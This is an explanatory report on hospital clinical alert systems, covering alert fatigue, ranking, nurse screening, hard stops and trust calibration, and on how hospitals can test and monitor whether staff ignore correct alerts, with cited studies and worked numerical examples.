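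Ranking keeps every alert but shows staff which to answer first. This helps when 100 alerts look identical but only five are worth answering. A good ranking uses both parts of the act-or-ignore threshold: the chance that the alert is true and the benefit of acting on it. A 10% chance of a cardiac arrest may deserve a faster response than a 50% chance of a mild infection.

The top rank keeps its meaning only if few alerts receive it. ABB makes this point about Milford Haven, and the target of 5% high-priority alarms reflects it. But 5% of the ward model's 114 alerts is about six, and 16 are true, so a hospital that copied the figure would have to give most true alerts a lower rank. Staff may then learn to ignore the lower ranks. Every rank, including the lowest, therefore needs a time limit for answering.

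### Nurses who screen alerts

Protective measures limit the harm from alerts that are still wrong or unanswered. In ISO 14971, the term covers protections in the device or its manufacture, so a hospital team would not strictly count, but it can serve the same purpose. At Duke University Hospital, specialist nurses screen the output of Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. They monitor all emergency patients remotely on a tablet, which shows a black card for a patient who already meets the criteria for sepsis and a red, orange or yellow card for one at high, medium or low risk. When a patient has a black or red card, a nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the treatment goes ahead.

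Screening by nurses spares physicians many false alerts, but the nurses may also discard true ones. Suppose the nurses receive the ward model's 114 alerts and pass on 12 of the 16 true ones and 20 of the 98 false ones. The physicians now get 32 calls with a PPV of 38%. If the physicians would have acted on half of the true alerts without screening, they would have helped eight patients. With screening, they must act on more than two-thirds of the 12 true calls to help more than eight.

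*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) reports interviews with eight of the Duke nurses and seven physicians. The nurses thought the system was accurate, and the implementation team had given them data on its success. The physicians trusted it less. They complained of false positives and missed cases, and one said they got a call every time they ordered blood cultures. Another described each call as "completely disruptive to workflow". So using a team to screen alerts can lead physicians to distrust the phone calls instead of the alerts, if the calls give them no new information.

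The calls could also come late. A physician busy with an emergency might be out of reach for an hour or two, and nurses sometimes waited to phone until they had enough information to feel confident. Some nurses found it hard to press a physician they had never met. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the programme, and the study did not measure how often anyone acted on a true alert.

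*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the Sepsis Watch model's accuracy on 205,005 visits to four other emergency departments. The model's C-statistic was at least 0.91, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25. Nurses screening these alerts would still see mostly false ones and could learn to distrust them too.

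### Escalating to a second person

If a nurse doesn't answer an alert within, say, 15 minutes, the software can send it to a colleague. If each of them misses 30% of true alerts for unrelated reasons, such as a dead phone battery, both miss only 9%. But learned distrust can lead both to ignore the same alert. If the colleague ignores 80% of the true alerts that the first nurse missed, 24% of all true alerts go unanswered.

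The colleague may have even more reason than the nurses to distrust the alerts. Suppose the nurses on the ward answer 70% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, because they can recognise some false alerts. About five true alerts and 59 false ones would then go to the colleague, so the PPV of the escalated alerts would be under 8%, compared with 14% for all alerts. Escalating only the highest-ranked alerts would reduce this problem, but the other unanswered alerts would have no backup.

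In industrial safety, analysts typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, according to HSE's *Control systems*. Exceptional care might reduce this to one in a hundred at best. A hospital safety case that assumes a colleague will always respond is therefore more optimistic than chemical industry practice.

### Hard stops

A hard stop blocks an order until the clinician deals with the warning. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested one at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert used a fixed rule, not machine learning. It appeared when a clinician tried to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely.

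*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the alert as a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get round it by phoning the pharmacist or by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the hard stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

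| | Hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Patients with delayed or missing treatment that the researchers linked to the alert | 4 | None reported |

The hospital's ethics board at first questioned the trial because denying the hard stop to the control group seemed unethical. After about six months, the board ended the trial early to protect patients in the hard-stop group. One of them waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. None of the four was harmed as a result, according to Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation.

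The alerts in the hard-stop group concerned only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had a treatment problem. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, so it is unknown whether it did more good than harm. Some patients also need both drugs, yet the trial's measure counted it as a success when a clinician wrongly gave up a necessary one.

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the two groups still differed at the end. Making an alert harder to dismiss therefore did not fully prevent alert fatigue. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports Strom's advice to use hard stops very sparingly, for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A deterioration alert with a PPV of 14% is a poor candidate for a hard stop because it would interrupt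 six patients' care unnecessarily for each correct interruption, and it often comes when there is no order to block.

### Telling users how accurate the alerts are

Information can correct users' mistaken estimates of how often an alert is right, but it cannot improve a poor alert. The most direct information is the positive predictive value (PPV), which could be stated as "about one in seven of these alerts is true". This would help a nurse who, by bad luck, has seen only one true alert in 25. In the Pennsylvania interviews, clinicians said that knowing how developers had built and tested a system would help them trust it. They also wanted the reasons for each alert and a clear next step.

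Knowing the PPV may not be enough to change behaviour. The students in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues knew the exact PPV, and some still answered a random share of alarms. The figure can also mislead if it comes from another hospital. A PPV calculated per stay, like the higher of the two Tufts figures, would encourage a nurse who receives every repeat alert to trust the alerts too much.

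Feedback on outcomes can tell nurses whether the alerts they ignored were true. Several Duke physicians asked for this feedback, especially on cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. Clinicians who used TREWS also said that learning of such a case might persuade them. But reporting only those cases would make the system look more accurate than it is. A fair monthly report on the ward model would give the share of alerts that were true, about one in seven, and include some of the false ones.

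Feedback can also frighten people. A Duke nurse recalled physicians who worried that they might be sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. Like the fear of jury verdicts, this worry can make physicians respond to more alerts without changing how much they trust them.

### Explanations only when trust is low

An explanation gives the user a way to judge a particular alert, but it can also make wrong advice persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant should explain itself only to users who trust it too little. Doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients with a simulated assistant that was right about 71% of the time. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the assistant's advice, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Participants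 who were not doctors answered science questions in the same way.

Trust strongly affected what the doctors did when they disagreed with the assistant. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

The researchers then compared three groups of 20 doctors. One group never saw explanations, one always did, and one saw them only after rating their trust at 4 or lower. A language model wrote the explanations, which supported the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong. Across the diagnosis task and two versions of the science task, explaining only at low trust reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% in low-trust cases and made final decisions 10% to 19% more accurate. Always showing explanations made the doctors'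 final decisions less accurate than never showing them.

When trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason also had the assistant give reasons why it might be wrong, and participants accepted 10% to 23% less of its wrong advice. In the science task, a forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

The experiment is good evidence that the same explanation can help one user and mislead another, but its conditions differed from those on a ward in important ways. The doctors learned the right answer after every case, and most of the advice was correct. They also reported their trust each time, which no nurse could do for every alert. The researchers' estimates of trust from behaviour alone were not accurate enough to identify moments of low or high trust. A hospital that guessed wrongly could show persuasive explanations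 to people who already trusted the alerts too much.

### More trust or better-calibrated trust

A measure that makes staff more willing to answer every alert also makes them answer more false ones. Suppose nurses act on half of the ward model's alerts, true and false alike. The hospital can run a campaign that urges them to respond, or rank the alerts so that the more probable ones stand out. In this invented example, both measures raise the response to true alerts from 50% to 75%:

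| | True alerts acted on (of 16) | False alerts acted on (of 98) | Share of actions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| After the campaign | 12 | About 74 | 14% |
| After ranking | 12 | 30 | 29% |

The campaign and ranking improve the response to true alerts equally, but the campaign adds about 25 unnecessary responses for four useful ones, while ranking removes 19 unnecessary responses. A hospital that measured only the response to true alerts would miss this difference.

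The campaign adds about six unnecessary responses for each useful one, so by the threshold formula it is justified if the benefit of a useful response is more than about six times the harm of an unnecessary one. If nurses respond with a bedside check, and the benefit is nine times the harm, they had been answering too few alerts and the campaign corrects that. If they respond by starting antibiotics without examining the patient, and the benefit is only three times the harm, the campaign does more harm than good.

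Calibrating trust means bringing a user's estimate of the chance that an alert is true closer to the real chance, which for some alerts means lowering it. Increasing trust raises all the estimates, even those that are already too high. Both can lead to similar behaviour while the model works well, but the behaviour differs when the model gets worse. If drift cut the PPV from 14% to 8%, below the 10% needed to make a bedside check worthwhile, nurses with well-calibrated trust would stop answering the less probable alerts and ask what had gone wrong. Nurses who had only learned to obey alerts would keep responding, and the hospital might take their high response rate as proof that the system was still working.

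## Testing and monitoring whether correct alerts are ignored

To tell whether a high response rate reflects well-founded trust or mere obedience, a hospital has to know which alerts were correct and what staff did about each one. The manufacturer can start collecting this evidence before any hospital switches the alerts on.

### Testing before release

In a typical usability test, a nurse tries new software for an hour or so while an observer watches. She has not yet seen it give false alerts and knows that the observer is interested in her response, so she will probably act on the first true alert. If she does, that shows she can understand the alert, but it is poor evidence of what she will do after three weeks on a ward where six out of seven alerts are false.

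Draft American guidance on AI devices also focuses on users' understanding. For example, Emergo by UL, a consultancy for device makers, says the manufacturer of a sepsis prediction tool should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert. A nurse could understand this and still dismiss the alert because the last six were wrong.

A practical guide by Rebecca Mathias and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2026, comes closer to addressing this problem. *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), from TU Dresden, the lead researchers' university, lists the risks the guide covers: misunderstood output, miscalibrated trust, automation bias, loss of skills, stress caused by technology, use beyond the intended purpose, and errors after system changes or between operating modes. Miscalibrated trust includes ignoring relevant recommendations as well as relying on them too heavily.

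Mathias and colleagues recommend that manufacturers define who will use a device, in what setting and for which tasks, and monitor how people use it after release. They also want manufacturers to tell users about changes to the system, which would have helped the nurses who kept ignoring alerts after a supplier had retrained the model. The researchers still have to test these recommendations in pilot projects, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

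A manufacturer can reproduce part of a nurse's experience in condensed form. It first runs the model in a hospital for several weeks, recording each alert without showing it to anyone. The log shows how many alerts nurses there would receive and at what PPV, which may differ from the manufacturer's own figures. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a sepsis model performed worse in two children's emergency departments than its vendor had reported.

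Test participants then work a simulated shift in which alerts have the same rate and PPV as in the log. They need another task, such as a medication round, because otherwise they gain nothing by ignoring an alert. They also need to find out whether each alert they answer is true, or they cannot learn the PPV. The final alert is true, and the observer records whether the participant answers it and how quickly.

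The learning model gives a rough idea of how many alerts should come first. After f false alerts and no true ones, a user's estimate is 1 ÷ (f + 2), so nine false alerts in a row bring it below 10%, the level below which a bedside check isn't worthwhile in the ward example. Real people may give up sooner, as the nurse did. A longer, more typical sequence of 49 alerts at a PPV of 14% would include seven true ones and leave the estimate at 8/51, or about 16%. That is still above 10%, so some participants should instead see an unlucky sequence, such as one true alert in 25.

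To test whether false alerts cause people to ignore correct ones, the manufacturer can randomly assign participants to sessions in which 14% or 50% of alerts are correct, and end both sessions with the same correct alert. If 60% of people would respond to that alert after the session with more false alerts and 90% after the other, a test with about 32 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller test can show that people ignore correct alerts but can't measure precisely how often. If three of 15 participants ignore the alert, the real share could be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

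Even a well-designed session lacks real patients, night-time tiredness and months of habit, so a good result is only mildly reassuring. A bad result deserves more weight, because people who ignore a true alert after two hours of false ones are unlikely to become more responsive after two months of them.

### Response rate to true alerts

After release, the most useful measure is the response rate to alerts that later prove true. A hospital needs this rate to calculate effective sensitivity. To measure it, the hospital has to establish which alerts were true and then check each patient's record for evidence that somebody acted, such as new measurements, a call to a doctor or an order for treatment.

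A click is weak evidence that a physician followed an alert. In a Seoul emergency department, many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug again. Park and colleagues therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Counting only first responses would have overstated how often physicians followed the advice.

Judging alerts only by what happened to the patient also makes the response rate look too low, because it leaves out alerts where treatment prevented deterioration. Suppose nurses act on ten of 16 true alerts, and prompt treatment prevents four of those ten patients from deteriorating. If the hospital counts an alert as true only when the patient later deteriorates, it will find 12 true alerts and six responses, a rate of 50%. The real rate is 10/16, or 63%. Reviewers can avoid this bias by judging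 whether the patient needed help when the alert came, using only the information available at that time.

### Time to action

Distrust may make people respond to alerts more slowly before they stop responding. In the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alerts mainly delayed responses to true ones. A hospital that records only whether staff responded would miss such a delay.

The median response time can mislead if it leaves out unanswered alerts. Suppose staff answer 60 of 100 true alerts in March, with a median time of 20 minutes. In June they answer only the 30 most obvious ones, with a median of 12 minutes. The median has improved, but staff have helped half as many patients. The share of all true alerts that staff answer within 30 minutes is a safer measure, because unanswered alerts lower it.

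Treatment times are easier to obtain but are less direct evidence of how staff responded to an alert. In the two children's emergency departments, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes after the sepsis model was introduced, a difference of borderline statistical significance. An average like this cannot show whether staff ignored some alerts and answered others very quickly.

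### Trends by user and unit

The overall acceptance rate can stay level even when clinicians in one part of a hospital accept a much smaller share of alerts than those elsewhere. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 rule-based alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the alerts in every year from 2020 to 2024, but acceptance was 96% in emergency medicine and 48% in family and internal medicine. A hospital can use such a difference to decide where to investigate, but not to identify the cause, which may be the patients rather than trust.

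*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert over six months at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers sorted overrides by site, department and job, and looked for points where an alert's daily count at least doubled or halved.

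In April 2023 there was a sharp rise in an alert warning staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Most of the overrides came from a single site. The hospital's panel of more than 30 experts didn't know the alert, and technical staff found no fault in its logic. Interviews revealed that the increase came around the time the organisation stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Al Wahsh and colleagues point out that a dashboard can show that a trend has changed but not why.

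Figures for individual users need more caution. A nurse may receive only two or three true alerts in a month, so one missed alert can halve her response rate. If managers use the figures to discipline people, staff have a reason to click "acknowledge" and do nothing else. Comparing units, or day and night shifts, gives managers more alerts to measure and puts less pressure on any one person.

### Reviewing overrides in patient records

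In a chart review, clinicians read the records behind a sample of overrides and decide whether each was appropriate. Karen Nanji and colleagues ran two of the largest such studies, both on rule-based drug alerts. In the first, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study*.

The second covered three years at one hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of these overrides appropriate, but the rate was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings and 2% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) cautions that the hospital used an older ordering system it had built itself, so the results may not apply to commercial software.

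A later study of kidney-related alerts in commercial software supports that caution. Clinicians overrode all 42,195 alerts in a year, but AHRQ PSNet's *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* (2021) reports that the alerts were nearly always inappropriate. Overriding them was therefore usually right, whereas in Nanji's study overriding the same type of alert was nearly always wrong. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's figures, or on its own after changing software.

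Inappropriate overrides also appear to put patients at risk. In six intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two pharmacists judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Possible or definite drug injuries were about six times as likely with inappropriate overrides as with appropriate ones, after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness.

The newest large review covers a language model rather than fixed rules. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. The assistant read what the clinician entered in the patient's record and showed a red alert for a critical concern. Experts examined 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully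 in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came after they had followed some or all of it. A log that counted partial compliance as acceptance would have missed these cases. So much of the advice was sound that frequent false alerts are unlikely to explain the unjustified decisions. Even a model that is usually right therefore needs this kind of monitoring.

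Reviewers who know that a patient died may judge an override more harshly. They should therefore decide whether an alert was correct before they learn what the clinician did or how the case ended. They should also examine some accepted alerts, because accepting an incorrect one can do harm too.

Staff comments can help explain the results. Stanford Hospital tried alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index, a trained model, on four units between January 2021 and November 2022. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* describes 778 free-text entries in which staff recorded reasons for a patient's deterioration and what they did about it. But staff who ignore an alert are unlikely to comment on it, so a hospital also has to interview them.

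### Two units with the same override rate

Many hospitals rely on the override rate because their software already records it. The following invented example shows how little it can reveal. Two units each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are true, and staff in both override 900:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts overridden | 0 | 90 |
| False alerts acted on | 0 | 90 |
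| False alerts overridden | 900 | 810 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Response rate to true alerts | 100% | 10% |

Staff in unit A act on every true alert. Staff in unit B act on 10% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, which is no better than choosing at random. If the model's sensitivity is 80%, its effective sensitivity is 80% in unit A and 8% in unit B.

A target for the override rate could make matters worse. If managers told both units to reduce it to 80%, unit A could comply only by acting on 100 false alerts. Unit B could comply by acting on another 100 alerts at random, about ten of them true, and would still miss about 80 true alerts. The override rates of 85% and 92% at the Department of Veterans Affairs also don't show whether the overridden alerts were correct.

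*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of research for nursing managers, also warns against treating overrides as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care. It recommends monitoring how often alerts call for action, how quickly staff respond, and why they override them.

A chart review of 100 of the 900 overrides in each unit is enough to show that unit B has a serious problem, but not to rule one out in unit A. Reviewers should find about ten true alerts in unit B's sample and none in unit A's. Finding ten would put unit B's response rate between about 6% and 19%. Even if reviewers find none in unit A, up to about 3% of its overrides could still have been wrong, which would mean as many as 27 missed true alerts and a response rate of 79% instead of 100%.

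### Trials in which people's responses change

A randomised trial can show whether alerts help patients, but the usual analysis assumes that a person's response to one alert does not depend on earlier ones, which is false when users have learned to distrust the alerts.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines the consequences mathematically, using data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge in that trial saw a computer's risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. The paper defines responsiveness as the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from the judge's own decision. In one of its models, responsiveness falls as the judge sees more errors. In another, it falls as the judge sees more high-risk predictions, correct or not. In a third, it rises as the judge sees the score in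 a larger share of cases.

A trial that hides alerts for a random half of patients can overstate how often clinicians will respond once the hospital uses the system for everyone. Suppose a clinician follows 80% of alerts at first, and her response rate falls by one percentage point for every 1% of her patients about whom she sees a false alert. If the system sends false alerts about 40% of her patients, her response rate will settle at 40%. In the trial, she sees false alerts about only 20% of them, so her response rate settles at 60%, and the trial overstates her eventual response rate by half. If people instead respond more as they become familiar with a system, the same trial will understate their response rate.

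Few trials deal with this problem. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 took account of changes in behaviour. They propose randomly assigning decision-makers to have the algorithm throughout, never, from a later date or until an earlier one. This is a simplified version with invented results for nurses on a ward:

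| Group | Alerts in months 1 and 2 | Alerts in month 3 | Deteriorating patients assessed in time, month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Off | Off | 50% |
| Throughout | On | On | 55% |
| Late start | Off | On | 75% |
| Early stop | On | Off | 45% |

The global effect is the difference between having alerts throughout and never having them, here a gain of five percentage points. It is the sum of the immediate effect, which is the benefit for nurses new to the alerts (a gain of 25 points), and the habituation effect, which is the change that comes with repeated exposure (a loss of 20 points). Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares nurses who have lost the alerts with those who never had them. In this example it is a loss of five points, perhaps because nurses had come to rely on the alerts to find sick patients.

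A trial with only the first two groups would show a gain of five points, and the hospital might conclude that the model was of little use. The late-start group shows that the alerts can help a great deal but the benefit wears off, so reducing false alerts may be worth trying before giving up on the model. The trial would not establish that distrust caused the decline, because overload could produce the same pattern.

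The extra groups make each comparison less precise because it involves fewer people. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and that alerts to one person do not affect another's decisions. Nurses on a ward talk to each other, so a hospital might have to assign whole wards to each group.

Agweyu and colleagues used the simpler design in their Kenyan trial, assigning each of 103 clinicians to work either with or without the assistant throughout. This avoided the problem of showing it to the same clinician for only some patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. With two groups, the trial could not separate clinicians' first reactions from their later habits.

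### Failures that incident reports miss

American manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they suspect that a medical device contributed to a death or injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that could do so. A correct alert that nobody acted on may not seem to meet either condition. This may help explain why, among 266 reports in the FDA's database from 2015 to October 2021 about safety events with machine-learning devices, 93% described problems with a device and 7% described problems with its use.

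Of the 18 use problems, 11 were mistakes in operating a device and seven were uses that the device's instructions ruled out. Neither category covers a correct alert that the user did not believe. In the nearest case, software recommended insulin together with carbohydrate, but the patient received only the insulin and their blood sugar fell too low.

The reports described few use problems, but more than half of these harmed a patient, compared with 13% of device problems. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they may never hear about an alert that a nurse dismissed. A single type of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, and few of the 25 devices resembled a system that sends deterioration alerts to a ward.

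Hospitals' own reporting systems also miss many incidents. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) cites an estimate that staff formally report only 10% to 20% of medication errors. The share is probably lower for ignored alerts, because a nurse who dismisses one usually believes it was false and sees nothing to report.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated several malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital and carried out the survey that the Veterans Affairs analysis cites. They conclude that malfunctions often last a long time and that an alert that fails to appear is particularly hard to detect. Doctors seldom notice a missing alert, though they complain about alerts they see too often. One rule-based alert, which reminded doctors to check thyroid function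 in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone, stopped working when another system changed the drug's internal identifier.

The survey had only 29 respondents. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* reports that two-thirds of them had a malfunction at least once a year. The Veterans Affairs analysis reports that 93% had one in the previous year, but that figure is probably the share who had ever had one.

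A hospital can find ignored alerts more reliably by reviewing every unexpected transfer to intensive care than by waiting for staff to report them. For each transfer, reviewers can check whether the model had sent an alert and what happened next. This would have uncovered the dismissed alert in the hypothetical ward case even if the nurse had told nobody about it.

### A monitoring plan

The following plan suits a hospital that uses the ward model. The triggers are examples, and each hospital would have to set its own:

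| Measure | Interval | Trigger | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts, whole hospital | Weekly | Doubles or halves | Technical manager of the model |
| PPV, whole hospital | Monthly | Below 10% | Technical manager of the model |
| Response rate to true alerts, by unit | Every three months | Below 55% | Nurse manager of the unit |
| Share of true alerts answered within 30 minutes, by unit | Every three months | Falls by 20 percentage points | Nurse manager of the unit |
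| Chart review of 100 overrides | Every three months and after each model update | Most overrides of one kind of alert were wrong | Two clinicians from other units |
| Staff's own estimates of the PPV | Every six months | Average is less than half the real PPV | Nurse educator |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | Every case | A true alert went unanswered | Patient-safety officer |

The response rate that triggers a warning to the manager should be low enough to allow for chance variation. A unit with 30 patients would receive about 44 true alerts in three months. If its nurses answer 70% of true alerts in the long run, the measured rate for a quarter will usually fall between 56% and 84%. A trigger at 70% would therefore send the manager a false warning about half the time, and she might learn to ignore the warnings. A trigger at 55% would send a false warning about once in 50 quarters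 and would still almost always catch a fall in the long-run rate to 40%.

One senior clinician should receive all the results and have the authority to change the threshold or pause the alerts. At the Mayo Clinic, people who propose a new alert have traditionally reported on its value within three months of its introduction. That is a sensible first check, but distrust can develop later, so measurement has to continue for as long as the hospital uses the model. The manufacturer also needs the results, because ISO 14971 requires it to review information from actual use.

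When the response rate falls, the other measures help the clinician choose a remedy. If the PPV has dropped to 5%, the model needs repair. If the PPV is still 14% but nurses estimate it at 4%, they need accurate information and feedback on the alerts they missed. If nurses estimate it correctly and still don't go to the bedside, the clinician should look at staffing on that shift before blaming distrust.
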